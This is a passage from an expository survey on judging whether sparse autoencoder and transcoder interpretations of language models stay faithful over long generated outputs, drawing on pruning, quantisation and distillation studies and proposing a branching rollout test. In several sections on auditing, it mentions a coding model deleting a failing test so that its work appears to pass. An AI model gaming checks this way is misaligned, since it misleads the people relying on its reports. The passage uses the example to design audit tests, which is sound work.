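They did this at all 28 layers and took attention and everything else from the reasoning model. Each transcoder has to explain only a difference, so it needs very few features. On average, between 0.1 and 10 are active per token, whereas ordinary transcoders typically need 20 to 200.

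The training objective also favours good predictions, because it penalises the KL divergence between the two models' outputs as well as errors in the activations. A further term, the *bridging loss*, feeds the output of one model's first layers into the other's remaining layers and penalises the KL divergence of the result. Without this term, the activations stayed about as close to the original's, but swapping in only some of the layers changed the predictions much more.

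For the next-token test, Hu and colleagues sampled 5 million tokens from the reasoning model and ran every version on them. Estimating KL(P ‖ Q) over whole outputs requires text from the original model. They then had the models answer questions from three mathematics benchmarks, MATH500, AMC23 and AIME25, and a science benchmark, GPQA Diamond. Two versions served as comparisons. The *hybrid* has the base model's MLPs and no transcoders. For the other, the researchers retrained the MLPs directly to imitate the reasoning model, with no interpretation and no limit on how many parts are active.

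| Model | Top token differs from the reasoning model's | Free-running answers |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.2% | Short, with lower accuracy |
| Hybrid | 28.5% | Slightly longer, with moderate gains on some mathematics benchmarks |
| Transcoders, 0.1 features per token | 13.6% | As long as the reasoning model's, with much of its accuracy gain |
| Transcoders, 10 features per token | 9.2% | As long as the reasoning model's, with slightly higher accuracy |
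| Retrained MLPs | 8.5% | An accuracy gap comparable to that of the transcoder versions |

The transcoder versions stayed coherent for thousands of tokens. Their answers averaged about the same length as the reasoning model's on each benchmark, from about 4,000 tokens on MATH500 to 13,000 on AIME25. These versions typically recovered 50 to 90 per cent of the accuracy the base model had gained from the further training.

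This is evidence that an interpreted model need not collapse when it reads its own output. At a disagreement rate of 9.2 per cent, the two models prefer different tokens at about 370 positions in a 4,000-token answer. They would almost never write the same text, yet many of the final answers are still right. A solution to a mathematics problem can take many forms, and a reasoning model often checks its work, so many of the differences probably don't make the final answer wrong.

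The hybrid prefers the same token as the reasoning model at 71.5 per cent of positions. Its top-1 disagreement is more than a third of the way from the base model's to the best transcoder version's, yet it shows little sign of reasoning when it generates text. The next-token scores put the models in roughly the right order, but nobody could have predicted from disagreement rates of 28.5 and 13.6 per cent that the long solutions would be missing in the first case and present in the second.

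A small number of tokens may account for this. Reasoning models often write words such as "wait", which lead them to reconsider what they just wrote. Hu and colleagues traced these words to 2.4 per cent of the transcoder features, or about 5,600. Removing those features from the interpreted model shortened its answers by more than half, with no loss of accuracy on three of the four benchmarks. A few rare words thus determine whether an answer ends or continues for thousands more tokens, but they hardly affect an average over all positions.

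When the researchers then suppressed the same features in the reasoning model itself, its answers also became shorter, and its accuracy fell slightly. So a conclusion drawn from the interpreted model's rollouts held at least roughly for the original. Very few studies check this, although it is closer to what an auditor needs than showing that the two models' average scores match.

It is less clear how far the result applies to ordinary interpretations. The base model's MLPs perform most of the computation here and remain unexplained, and a replacement model with a full transcoder at every layer would have much larger errors. Hu and colleagues also trained their transcoders on reasoning transcripts, so the benchmarks were similar to the training data.

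Recovering 50 to 90 per cent of an accuracy gain is also not the same as matching the original. Hu and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in training data, not to the transcoders, because the retrained MLPs fell short by a similar amount. Even if the transcoders are not at fault, someone who used the interpreted model to predict how often the original succeeds would underestimate it. The benchmarks are also small. AIME25 has 30 problems, so a single problem changes accuracy by 3.3 percentage points. Average length and accuracy don't show whether the models solve the same problems or make the same mistakes.

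### Comparing finished images

Image generators offer another way to test whole outputs. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) trained transcoders for FLUX.1 [schnell], a diffusion model. A diffusion model starts from random noise and, guided by a written prompt, removes part of it at each of several steps (four here). Each step takes the previous step's result as input, much as a language model takes the tokens it has already generated as input.

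The first 16 blocks of the network each contain two MLPs, one for the image and one for the text of the prompt. Mazur and colleagues replaced all 32 of these with transcoders, without error terms, and generated images for 512 prompts. The later blocks, for which they had trained no transcoders, ran unchanged. They compared the finished images with the original model's in latent form, the compressed grid of numbers that a decoder turns into pixels. If a and b are the two grids, each with n numbers, the scores are

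cosine similarity = a · b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

mean squared error = ‖a − b‖² / n

The cosine similarity between the grids averaged 0.784, where 1 means that they are proportional, and the squared error averaged 0.479. If both grids have the same overall size, a similarity of 0.784 means that the squared difference between them is 2 × (1 − 0.784), or 43 per cent, of the squared size of either. Judged by eye, the images kept their composition, object placement and style, but textures, small objects and sharp edges changed.

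This tests whole outputs because nothing returns the interpreted model to the original's path between steps. An error in the first step changes the input to the second, and the final score includes the error's effects on later steps. Mazur and colleagues say they ran the test because small errors in single blocks can compound over 16 blocks and four steps, so the accuracy of each transcoder doesn't show that they work together.

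They also measured how much a tiny error can grow. They built a local replacement model for one step at a time and ran the original model for the others. The replacement included the error terms, so it differed from the original only by rounding errors. Substituting it at the last step gave a squared error of 0.000079 in the finished grid. Substituting it at the first of the four steps gave 0.025, about 300 times as large. They attribute the increase to later steps amplifying the rounding errors.

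A similarity of 0.784 is hard to judge without a reference point, such as the similarity between two images that the original model makes from slightly different noise. The figure also can't be applied to language, because a small error at a near-tie between tokens can change all the text that follows, while an image can shift slightly everywhere and still look much the same. But the same test design, running the whole process on the interpretation and comparing the output, can be used for language.

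### Suppressing a feature as the model writes

Many experiments with SAEs involve long outputs, but for a different purpose. In *Thinking vs. NoThinking*, Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE on one layer of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the reasoning model that Hu and colleagues also studied. They took the three features most active on easy mathematics problems, reduced each in turn while the model wrote its reasoning, and compared the outputs with those of the unaltered model.

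| Feature suppressed | Change in output length | Change in lexical diversity | Final answers still in the required box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28634 | +454% | −63% | 0% |
| 4416 | +410% | −37% | 10% |
| 8893 | +107% | −42% | 0% |

Suppressing feature 28634 made the outputs about five and a half times as long and much more repetitive, with many more phrases such as "let me think". Cheng and colleagues interpret this as compensation: the model keeps writing because it can't reach an answer in its usual way.

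The fall in diversity is partly an effect of length, because long texts reuse common words. If an output grew this much without adding any new words, its diversity would fall by 82 per cent. It fell by 63 per cent, so the number of different words roughly doubled. The missing answers are stronger evidence of damage, since a program that looks for the boxed result would mark all these outputs wrong.

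The researchers changed the model on purpose, so these results don't measure fidelity. Suppressing a feature that matters should change the output, so a large difference supports their explanation. A fidelity test would insert the SAE and leave every feature at its normal strength, and any difference would count against the SAE. The same test would be a useful control here. If the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation during suppression, the control would show how much of the repetition, if any, comes from reconstruction error.

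Other researchers prevent this problem by keeping what the SAE misses. *From Outcome to Representation* (2026), a study of mathematical reasoning in two language models, adds the error term back so that the SAE doesn't degrade the model's performance. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) leaves the activation x in place and subtracts only the contributions of the chosen features:

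x′ = x − Σ zⱼdⱼ, summed over the chosen features j

where zⱼ is the activity of a feature and dⱼ its direction. Both methods suit a study of what a feature does, but neither tests the SAE as a stand-in, because everything it misses is still there.

No published study appears to have run a language model on SAE or transcoder reconstructions, without error terms, while it wrote programs or used tools, and compared the results with the original model's. Even Shabalin and Piotrowski (October 2026) judge their replacement models by next-token predictions. The results on mathematics may not carry over to code and agent tasks, because a solution can stay correct through hundreds of changes in wording, while one wrong character can make a command fail.

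## What other pairs of nearly identical models show

Researchers have run other slightly altered models on long tasks more often than interpreted ones. Engineers shrink models by *pruning* them, which means removing weights, neurons or whole layers, or by *quantising* them, which means storing their numbers with fewer digits. They also *fine-tune* models, which means training them further on new examples to teach a skill. Each method produces a close copy of a known model, so researchers can check whether small changes in next-token predictions lead to small changes in long outputs.

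How far the results apply to interpreted models depends on the kind of error. Pruning the least active neurons resembles an interpretation that Shabalin and Piotrowski tested, which kept only the 50 or so most active neurons at each token. The other changes are less similar, since quantising shifts every weight slightly and fine-tuning pushes a model towards a goal, whereas an SAE or transcoder loses whatever a few dictionary entries can't express. Larger SAEs still do badly on largely the same tokens as smaller ones. These comparisons can show how a small change might lead to a large one, but their failure rates don't apply to interpreted models.

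### Pruned models that repeat themselves

*Batch-wise Adaptive Pruning* (Kim, Takashiro and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of pruning reasoning models while they generate text. One of the models was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, for which Hu and colleagues had trained transcoders. An existing method, TEAL, removes neurons whose activity falls below a fixed threshold. Answering several prompts at once requires removing the same neurons for all of them, so Kim and colleagues averaged the activity over the prompts before applying TEAL's threshold. Their own method ranks the neurons, keeps the top half, and updates the ranking every 20 tokens.

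They gave the models the 500 competition problems in MATH500, four at a time, with both methods set to remove half of the neurons. The unpruned model solved 91.8 per cent of the problems, compared with 71.0 per cent with the new method and 11.2 per cent with TEAL. With TEAL, 96.8 per cent of the outputs ended in repetitive loops, compared with 2.2 per cent with the new method. They counted an output as a loop if at least 80 per cent of its four-word sequences were repeats. Three other reasoning models gave similar results.

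One problem was to find the probability that the product of two dice rolls is divisible by 5, which is 11/36. The model pruned with TEAL found 11/36, but then kept writing "Wait" and repeating the answer until it reached the length limit, so the grader marked the answer wrong.

At a target of 40 per cent, TEAL still solved 90.8 per cent of the problems, so a test at that setting alone would have given little reason to expect the collapse at 50 per cent.

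TEAL does badly because the averaging changes how many neurons fall below the threshold, so it no longer removes the intended half. With one prompt at a time, it solved 86.8 per cent. A next-token test at the failing setting might have exposed the damage, but Kim and colleagues report neither KL divergence nor perplexity. They report six benchmarks with short outputs, on which TEAL averaged 63.3 per cent and the unpruned model 64.1. But they don't state how many prompts shared a set of neurons in that test, and if it was one, TEAL also does well on the long problems at that setting. The study shows that a pruned model can fail badly at generation, but not that its next-token scores were good when it failed.

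The Griffin method selects the important neurons while the model reads the prompt and uses only those for the whole answer. It solved 14.8 per cent of the problems. Kim and colleagues attribute this to changes in activity over a long solution, where an important neuron typically stops firing and then fires again about 20 tokens later. A circuit that a researcher finds on a single prompt could become outdated in the same way. When Kim and colleagues renewed their own selection of neurons every 2 tokens instead of every 20, accuracy rose from 71.0 to 88.2 per cent. Some of that gain must come from the full model, which runs at every renewal and so generates half of the tokens when the selection is renewed every 2.

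### Loops on which both models agree

Removing whole layers also causes loops. In *ShortOPD*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) removed layers from the 36-layer Qwen3-4B-Instruct, starting with those that changed the residual stream least. They had each version answer 192 prompts on mathematics, code and general topics. Repetition became more common with each layer removed, up to about 12. With nine layers removed, 84 per cent of the outputs ended in a loop, and one consisted largely of the word "step".

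With more than about 13 layers removed, the repetition rate fell, because the text had become a jumble of symbols and word fragments with too little structure to keep repeating itself. The variety of word pairs, another common sign of healthy text, rose again at the same point. A researcher who looked only at these two measures might think the model had recovered. With 35 or more layers removed, every output was a single token repeated.

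Zhang, Yuan and colleagues also compared the next-token probabilities of the original model and the version with nine layers removed, on text that the pruned version had written. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergences of the two distributions from their midpoint, was 0.051 on ordinary tokens and 0.0014 inside loops. The original model also gave the repeated tokens probabilities close to 1, with an average loss of 0.00003 nats, compared with 0.68 on ordinary tokens. So the original model would very probably continue a loop that was already in its context, and the two models differ in how often they start one.

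This is a problem for any test that averages divergence over an altered model's own outputs. Suppose an output has 2,000 tokens and starts to loop after 200. At these rates the total divergence is

200 × 0.051 + 1,800 × 0.0014 = 12.7

or 0.0064 per token. An output of 2,000 ordinary tokens would have an average of 0.051, eight times as high. The broken output would look like the closer match, whether the researcher reported the average or the total.

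Like the other pruning study, this one has no divergence scores on fixed text for the same models. The rise and fall of repetition therefore shows that generation failed, but not that a next-token test would have missed the failure.

### Training on given text and on the model's own text

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues came closer to a direct comparison when they tried to repair the version with nine layers removed. They trained copies of it in several ways:

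- One copy learned to predict prewritten answers.
- Another read the same answers and learned to reproduce the original model's next-token probabilities on them, which is training for next-token fidelity.
- A third wrote its own outputs and learned to reproduce the original model's probabilities on those.

They then tested the copies on four multiple-choice benchmarks and on eight tasks that require writing an answer. The table gives the average scores out of 100.

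| Model | Multiple choice | Written answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.7 | 75.2 |
| Pruned, no repair | 45.7 | 5.7 |
| Trained to predict prewritten answers | 74.9 | 21.2 |
| Trained to match the original on prewritten answers | 74.4 | 30.5 |
| Trained to match the original on its own outputs | 67.6 | 48.5 |

The copy trained to match the original on prewritten answers scored within 2.3 points of it on multiple-choice questions, but got less than half the original's score on written answers. The copy trained on its own outputs did worse than the first copy on multiple choice but much better on written answers, so choosing between them by multiple-choice score would have favored the one that wrote worse answers.

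This supports the idea that a model can match another on given text and still write badly, though the comparison has two weaknesses. The copies that learned from the original's probabilities differed in the divergence they minimised as well as in their training texts. The researchers also didn't report how closely the first of these copies matched the original on fixed text, so its next-token fidelity may have been poor too. Training on given text doesn't always fail in this way, since Hu and colleagues trained their transcoders on existing transcripts and got coherent solutions thousands of tokens long.

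*The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) suggests why pruned models can do well at multiple choice but badly at writing. The correct answer is often still among the model's likelier candidates, but greedy decoding no longer picks it. Multiple choice only requires the model to rank the right option above a few alternatives, while writing the answer requires a usable token to outrank the rest of the vocabulary at every step.

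Whole solutions follow the same pattern. With only four layers removed, Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved 49.0 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems in one attempt, while the original solved 88.1 per cent. Given 64 attempts, the pruned version solved 91.2 per cent at least once. The correct solutions were therefore still within the pruned model's distribution, but at a much lower probability. This doesn't make the pruned model as good as the original, which had only one attempt, and a user wouldn't know which of the 64 answers to believe.

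### Flips behind a steady average

A quantised model may have almost the same accuracy as the original while answering individual questions differently. To measure this, Dutta and colleagues introduced *flips* in *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024). A flip is a question that one model gets right and the other gets wrong, in either direction. Counting flips between Gemma 2 with and without an SAE inserted would show, for example, whether gains on some MMLU questions hid losses on others.

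Accuracy and perplexity measure a model's capability, while flips and KL divergence measure its distance from another model. An engineer compressing a model might care only about capability, but distance matters more for testing an interpretation. Flips count answers that change between right and wrong, so they miss changes from one wrong answer to another.

Dutta and colleagues' results mostly support next-token tests. On multiple-choice questions, they found that KL divergence over the tokens of the answer options correlated well with flips, but this may not hold for long outputs. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a paper on small decision models, cites a later finding that the flip rate of 19 compressed language models was close to the average total variation between their distributions and the originals'.

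Converting a divergence into a number of changed decisions is harder when the text varies. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) counted how often the most probable token changed on fixed text in 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed versions of models. The count rose as a power of the square root of KL divergence. But for the same average KL, fewer top tokens changed on school mathematics problems than on ordinary prose, because a few tokens in the mathematics problems accounted for most of the divergence.

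A KL divergence of 1 nat can change at most one top choice if it is all on one token, but it could change many if it is spread over hundreds of positions where the top tokens are nearly tied. Fewer changes may do just as much harm, though, if they alter the numbers in a calculation. Average KL on web text is therefore a poor guide to how many top choices will change in a mathematical solution, or how much those changes will matter.

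Kim and colleagues ran a small test of quantisation on long reasoning by rounding the weights of their pruned models to 8 bits. Average accuracy over five reasoning benchmarks went from 54.0 to 54.3 per cent for the model based on Qwen, and from 34.5 to 38.4 per cent for one based on Llama. So this much rounding did no visible harm to solutions that can run to thousands of tokens. Some answers must have changed for the Llama-based model's average to rise by 3.9 points, but we can't tell how many without a count of flips.

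### Rounding errors in the same model

A long answer can change even when the weights stay the same. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) ran models with greedy decoding in 12 settings that differed in the type and number of graphics processors and in how many prompts were handled at once. Accuracy and output length varied between settings, even though greedy decoding makes no random draws.

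The cause is rounding. Language models often run with 16-bit numbers, and the result of a sum then depends on the order of the additions. BF16, a common 16-bit format, can't represent 257 and rounds it to 256. Adding 1 to 256 twice therefore gives 256, but adding the two 1s together first gives 258. Different hardware settings add the same numbers in different orders.

Rounding errors are tiny, but in reasoning models the two most probable tokens often have almost the same probability. A rounding error can then swap them and change the rest of the output. The variation almost disappeared with 32-bit numbers.

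It would thus be unreasonable to require an interpreted model to reproduce the original's text word for word, because the original may not reproduce its own text at ordinary numerical precision. This variation is part of the noise floor for any comparison of long outputs. It also confirms that near-ties between candidate next tokens are common in the kind of model that writes the longest answers.

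### Four tokens in a hundred

Whether a redirected output gives a different result depends on which tokens change. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied this with the base model Qwen3-4B-Base and a copy trained further by reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards solutions that reach the correct answer. They used 120 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and let each model write up to 8,192 tokens.

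In the main experiment, the program gave the base model and the trained model the text so far at every step. If their most probable tokens differed, which happened at about 4 per cent of positions, the program used the trained model's token. Otherwise, it sampled the next token from the base model.

| How the program wrote the solution | Solved in one attempt |
|---|---|
| Base model alone | 10.00% |
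| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.23% |
| The same, with the base model's own top token wherever the models disagreed | 14.74% |
| Trained model's top token wherever the models disagreed | 18.44% |
| Trained model alone | 19.32% |

Replacing 4 per cent of the tokens recovered about 90 per cent of the gain from training, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 77 to 109 per cent. The average solution also grew from 3,248 tokens to 6,217, close to the trained model's 6,504. Results on MATH500 were similar for this pair and two others.

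*Sparse but Critical* (2026) puts the trained model's tokens into the base model's outputs, and the base model's tokens into the trained model's outputs. The second swap is closer to what happens when an interpretation spoils a few tokens of a good solution. Zhang, Lu and colleagues describe the earlier paper's findings as similar to theirs.

On these texts, the base and trained models had the same top token at about 96 per cent of positions, yet one solved almost twice as many problems as the other. Hu and colleagues' best transcoder version disagreed with its original more often, at 9.2 per cent of positions, but kept much of the original's accuracy. The models and texts differ, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable. Still, neither rate alone shows whether two models will get similar results.

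The tokens that matter are also hard to recognise. In a sample of successful solutions, about three-quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording, and only 2.6 per cent were opening or pause words such as "Alright" and "Wait" or the prefix "Re". The trained model writes "Wait" much more often than the base model, but forcing the base model to write it after certain formulas lowered accuracy to 4.48 per cent. The word seems to help only where the trained model would use it. Four per cent of a 6,217-token solution is about 250 tokens, and the experiment doesn't show how many of them were necessary.

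Similar accuracy on single attempts can also hide a difference in how successes are spread over the problems. In a larger run, the mixed procedure solved 19.0 per cent of the problems in one attempt and the trained model 19.8 per cent. Given 256 attempts, the mixed procedure solved 67.5 per cent at least once and the trained model 61.4 per cent.

### One word in a translation

*SAE on activation differences*, a short project on the chat and base versions of Gemma 2 2B, isolated the effect of one token. The researchers took the chat model's reply to an inappropriate prompt and cut it off just before the word "you". At that point, the base model gave a quotation mark a probability of 0.99. They then had the base model continue the text many times with the quotation mark added and many times with "you" added. It translated the phrase in question into English in 92 per cent of the continuations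 after the quotation mark and 71 per cent of those after "you".

Since the same model wrote every continuation, the 21-percentage-point difference comes from that one token. The researchers conclude that the change of word partly explains how the chat model can refuse. It can't be the whole explanation, because the base model still usually translated the phrase after "you".

The result also shows what a next-token score leaves out. Where a model chooses between two tokens and then behaves the same way as the original,

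change in result = change in the token's probability × difference in results after the two tokens

Suppose an interpreted version of the base model gave each of the two tokens a probability of 0.5 but was otherwise perfect. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the original gave "you" the remaining 0.01. The share of translations would then fall by 0.49 × 21, or about 10 percentage points, and the KL divergence at that token would be 0.64 nats. If both tokens had led to a translation equally often, the share wouldn't have changed, but the divergence would still have been 0.64 nats because it depends only on the probabilities. In the earlier invented example of one reversed decision, the second factor (21 here) was as large as it can be.

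The project lasted two weeks, and its findings are preliminary. The result comes from a single prompt, which the researchers chose because the two models differed strongly on it, so it doesn't show how common such tokens are.

### Bridges and gardens

*The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation* tries to measure how much a deviation at each point matters. It calls a position a *bridge* if the next token must be exact, such as a plus sign in a derivation, and a *garden* if several tokens would do, such as "excellent" or "great" in a conversation. To tell them apart, imagine that the teacher model writes as usual, except that after one particular text s it always writes the token a. Measure the average divergence between student and teacher on these altered outputs, and compare it with the average on the teacher's normal ones. The sensitivity is

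κ(a | s) = (average divergence with a forced − average divergence normally) / probability of reaching s

If the teacher reaches s with probability 0.1, and forcing a raises the average divergence from 0.010 to 0.014 nats, then κ is 0.004/0.1, or 0.04. The paper's bound on exposure bias weights each deviation's difference in probability by its κ. A position is a bridge if its κ values add up to more than a chosen threshold.

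The analysis began with a puzzling result from training a 3-billion-parameter student on text from a 7-billion-parameter teacher. When the student learned the teacher's full next-token probabilities, it averaged 51.9 per cent on four reasoning benchmarks. Mixing in ordinary training on the single tokens that the teacher had written raised the average to 53.6 per cent, even though the student's probabilities then matched the teacher's less closely on the teacher's text. They matched more closely on the student's own text. The researchers propose that training on single tokens teaches the student to avoid risky alternatives at bridges, while training on full probabilities preserves the variety in gardens.

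Here too, a fixed-text score ranks two models in the wrong order for generation. But κ counts only later disagreement between the two models, so it doesn't quite measure what matters for a task. If a coding model deletes a failing test, the student and teacher may agree perfectly afterwards that all tests pass. The sensitivity of that step could then be close to zero, even though it ruined the work. Repetitive loops cause the same problem, because the pruned and original models agreed most closely inside them.

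### Different wording and the same result

There is also good evidence that many deviations do little harm. With one prompt at a time, TEAL removed about half of the neurons from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which still solved 86.8 per cent of the MATH500 problems, compared with 91.8 per cent for the unpruned model. On 100 school mathematics problems the two scored 91 and 92 per cent. Removing that many neurons must alter the wording of nearly every long solution, so most solutions that departed from the original's text must still have reached the correct answer, which no one would have predicted from the worst-case sums of KL divergence.

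Not every task is so forgiving. On graduate-level science questions, the same pruned model dropped from 52.5 to 43.4 per cent. When Zhang, Yuan and colleagues removed four layers from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the damage varied even more:

| Task | Original model | Four layers removed | Share of score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 88.1% | 49.0% | 56% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH500) | 89.4% | 17.7% | 20% |
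| Writing short programs (HumanEval) | 75.0% | 2.7% | 4% |

The low score for programs fits the idea that code has more places where a token must be exact. But the tasks also differ in difficulty and answer length, so this can't be the whole explanation. All three rows describe one model with the same layers removed, so any single next-token score for it would correspond to three very different drops in task performance.

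Average accuracy also can't distinguish outputs that return to the same answer from changes between right and wrong answers that cancel out. The translation experiment is better suited to this question because it branches one text at the token where two models differ, has the same model finish both branches many times, and counts how often they end in the same result.

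## What a fuller fidelity test would measure

A test of an interpretation could branch texts as the translation experiment did, and combine this with measurements that researchers have so far made separately. Nobody appears to have published the whole sequence for an interpreted language model. The table shows which steps have a precedent.

| Step | Published practice or proposal |
|---|---|
| State the claim, its scope and an acceptable margin | Published for compressed models; a proposal for interpretations |
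| Choose tasks that match the claim | Ordinary benchmark practice |
| Let both models generate many times, without the original's error terms | Published for mathematical reasoning and for images |
| Run the original twice to find the noise floor | Published for other comparisons |
| Run a damaged or smaller model as well | Published for scores on fixed text; a proposal for rollouts |
| Compare the texts token by token, and see whether they rejoin | Published in parts, for other pairs of models |
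| Compare tool calls, results and flips | Flips published for compressed models; tool calls a proposal |
| Make the same change inside both models | Published in parts |
| Report sparsity and human understanding beside fidelity | Published |

### The claim and the tasks

The claim that an interpretation is faithful is too vague to test. A testable claim would be that the interpreted model's success rate is within 3 percentage points of the original's when both are asked to fix bugs in sessions of up to 200 commands. An auditor might instead want to claim that the two models delete failing tests equally often, which requires different tasks and a much smaller margin.

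The tasks should come from the population the claim describes and should not overlap with the text used to train the interpretation. They should also vary in difficulty, because a task that the original model always solves can show a drop in performance but not an improvement.

Ordinary sessions may contain too few cases of rare behaviour to compare the two models. If the original model deletes a failing test in one session out of 200, 500 sessions will contain about two or three cases. Even if the interpreted model never does it in 500 sessions, its true rate could still be as high as about 0.6 per cent. Researchers can add tasks designed to elicit cheating, but should report those results separately because the rates don't apply to ordinary use.

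### Running the interpreted model on its own

The original and interpreted models start from the same prompts, with the same tools and decoding settings. The interpreted model computes its own attention at every new token and gets no error terms from the original. Each replaced layer must also take its input from the earlier replaced layers, as in the sequential mode of Poduval and colleagues.

This last condition can greatly change the result. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) replaced all four MLPs of a 67-million-parameter model with transcoders trained to preserve its predictions. Some transcoders were trained on clean inputs, the activations that the original model computes. When tested on clean inputs, the best of these raised the loss by only 0.18 nats, but that test needs the original model to supply each layer's input. When each layer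 instead received the output of the replaced layers before it, the transcoders trained on clean inputs raised the loss by about 2.9 to 3.5 nats.

The opposite mismatch also raised the loss. Transcoders trained on altered inputs increased it by 1.6 to 2.2 nats on clean inputs, compared with as little as 0.32 nats on altered ones. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that these transcoders had learned to compensate for one another's errors instead of copying each MLP. A low loss in the sequential mode is therefore necessary for generation, but it doesn't show that each part of the interpretation is right.

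### A noise floor and a weaker model

Differences between rollouts are hard to interpret without a baseline. Running the original model twice on every task measures the noise floor, which includes random draws, rounding errors and any unpredictability in the tools. Running a deliberately weakened model shows how large the differences are when fidelity is known to be lower. If the test can't distinguish the weakened model from the original, passing it is weak evidence of fidelity.

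A checkpoint from partway through the original model's training would serve well as the weakened model. Bushnaq and colleagues use such checkpoints to interpret the loss of their own method, which splits a model's weight matrices into about 10,000 simple pieces and keeps only those that matter for each token. The original model's loss was 2.71 nats. Keeping only the pieces marked as important raised it to 2.94, a level the original had reached after 11.8 per cent of its training.

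They made this comparison on fixed text. A fuller test could extend it to rollouts by giving the same tasks to the interpreted model and to a version of the original saved during training that has the same loss. If the saved version's results match the original's as often as the interpreted model's do, the interpretation has captured no more of the original's particular behaviour than a partly trained version shares. Bushnaq and colleagues generated text with their interpreted model, but they compared the samples with the original's only by reading them, and judged most to be similar.

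### Where two texts part and whether they rejoin

The total divergence between whole outputs is a sum over tokens, so a researcher can plot it by position. This takes two curves, one for each model's texts:

D₁(t) = E[ KL(p ‖ q) at token t ], on texts from the original

D₂(t) = E[ KL(q ‖ p) at token t ], on texts from the interpreted model

Here p and q are the next-token distributions of the original and interpreted models. If D₂ rises with t while D₁ stays flat, the interpreted model is probably moving into text where it no longer matches the original. But only long outputs reach the late positions, so if hard tasks produce longer outputs, a rise may reflect task difficulty rather than accumulated errors. Repetitive loops also need a separate count, since the two models may agree almost perfectly inside them.

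Another simple measurement is the first token at which the two models' greedy outputs differ, which will usually come early. At the 9.2 per cent disagreement rate of Hu and colleagues' best transcoder version, the outputs would first differ after about ten tokens if disagreements were evenly spread, yet that version still got many answers right. The first difference is therefore useful mainly as a place to start a branching test.

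Suppose the original begins a bug fix with *test* and the interpreted model begins with *edit*. The researcher has each model continue 100 times from each of these beginnings and records how often the repair works. The figures here are invented:

| Beginning | Original finishes | Interpreted model finishes |
|---|---|---|
| *test* | 80% | 76% |
| *edit* | 79% | 45% |

The original model gets nearly the same result from either beginning, but the interpreted model does much worse after *edit*, the beginning it would choose itself. In the translation experiment, one model finished both branches. Here both models need to, because the divergence would look harmless if only the original did. With 100 rollouts per cell, the 31-point gap in the second column is far too large to be chance, though a 4-point gap could easily be due to chance.

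Repeating this at many divergences gives a rejoining rate, which is the share of divergences after which the result changes by no more than a chosen amount. In a stricter version for code, two rollouts rejoin only when their files have the same contents again, whatever the models wrote in between.

Some differences do not affect a final score, such as the roundabout routes to a correct answer that Ran-Milo and colleagues constructed. A test should therefore compare the whole distribution of output lengths, including the share of outputs that reach the length limit, and count loops and refusals. It should count refusals of harmful and harmless requests separately. If an interpreted model refuses ten fewer harmful requests and ten more harmless ones than the original, the two models have the same total, but the interpreted model is a worse guide to the original's safety than that total suggests.

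### When the tools reply differently

An agent's text includes tool outputs, and these change after a divergence too. Suppose the original model runs the tests first and one fails, while the interpreted model edits the file before running the tests and they all pass. A researcher who replayed the original's transcript would show the interpreted model a failure that its edit had already fixed.

The tools therefore have to run live, and each rollout has to start with its own identical copy of the files and services. If the state is saved at each step, later rollouts can branch from there. This procedure is a proposal, since none of the interpretability studies described so far has used it.

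Tool replies can increase or reduce a difference between the interpreted model and the original. If the interpreted model gets one character of a file path wrong, it receives an error message, and everything it does afterwards responds to that message. But it can also learn from a failed test exactly what it got wrong. Neither effect appears directly in the KL total, because tool replies add zero to it. Search results and timings can also change on their own, so the two runs of the original should take place under the same conditions as the interpreted model's run.

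For each rollout, the researcher would record the model's tool calls in order, with their arguments, along with any errors and the final state of the files. The researcher would then compare what the commands changed, which would catch differences an auditor cares about, such as a missing test file. Comparing the text of the commands would count harmless differences, such as the use of two equivalent commands to list a folder.

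### Five hundred tasks

Suppose each model attempts 500 tasks once. The original solves 400 and the interpreted model 395, so accuracy falls from 80 to 79 per cent. The invented results for individual tasks look less reassuring:

| | Interpreted model succeeds | Interpreted model fails |
|---|---|---|
| Original succeeds | 340 | 60 |
| Original fails | 55 | 45 |

Of the 500 tasks, 60 are losses and 55 are gains, so 115 tasks, or 23 per cent, flip. Suppose that two runs of the original differ on only 8 per cent. With this many tasks, chance can't plausibly explain the gap.

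The interpreted model gives the same result as the original on 77 per cent of tasks. Guessing that the original would solve every task would be right 80 per cent of the time. The interpreted model estimates the original's average accuracy well, but on this measure it predicts individual results less accurately than that guess.

We can also estimate how far apart the models are on a typical task. Let p and q be their chances of solving a given task. Then, on average over tasks and independent runs,

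flips between models = ½ × flips between two runs of the original + ½ × flips between two runs of the interpreted model + average of (p − q)²

If the interpreted model also differs from itself on 8 per cent of tasks, the last term is 0.23 − 0.08 = 0.15. Its square root is 0.39, so the models' chances on a task typically differ by about 39 percentage points, even though their averages differ by 1. If the interpreted model instead differs from itself on 20 per cent of tasks, the typical difference falls to 30 points. Because the result depends on this rate, it is worth running the interpreted model twice as well.

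### Testing for equivalence

McNemar's test, the usual test for paired results, can't show that average accuracy is the same to within 3 points. It checks whether 60 losses and 55 gains are more uneven than chance would produce, and they aren't (p is about 0.64). But *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) points out that failing to detect a difference is not evidence of equivalence, because a small enough test never detects anything.

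A claim of equivalence needs a margin, declared in advance, and enough data to rule out differences beyond it. The standard method is called TOST, for two one-sided tests. One test has to rule out a loss of 3 points or more, and the other a gain of 3 points or more. With each test at the 5 per cent level, this amounts to checking that the 90 per cent confidence interval lies inside the margin. In the example,

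difference = (55 − 60) / 500 = −0.01

standard error = √[ (0.23 − 0.01²) / 500 ] = 0.0214

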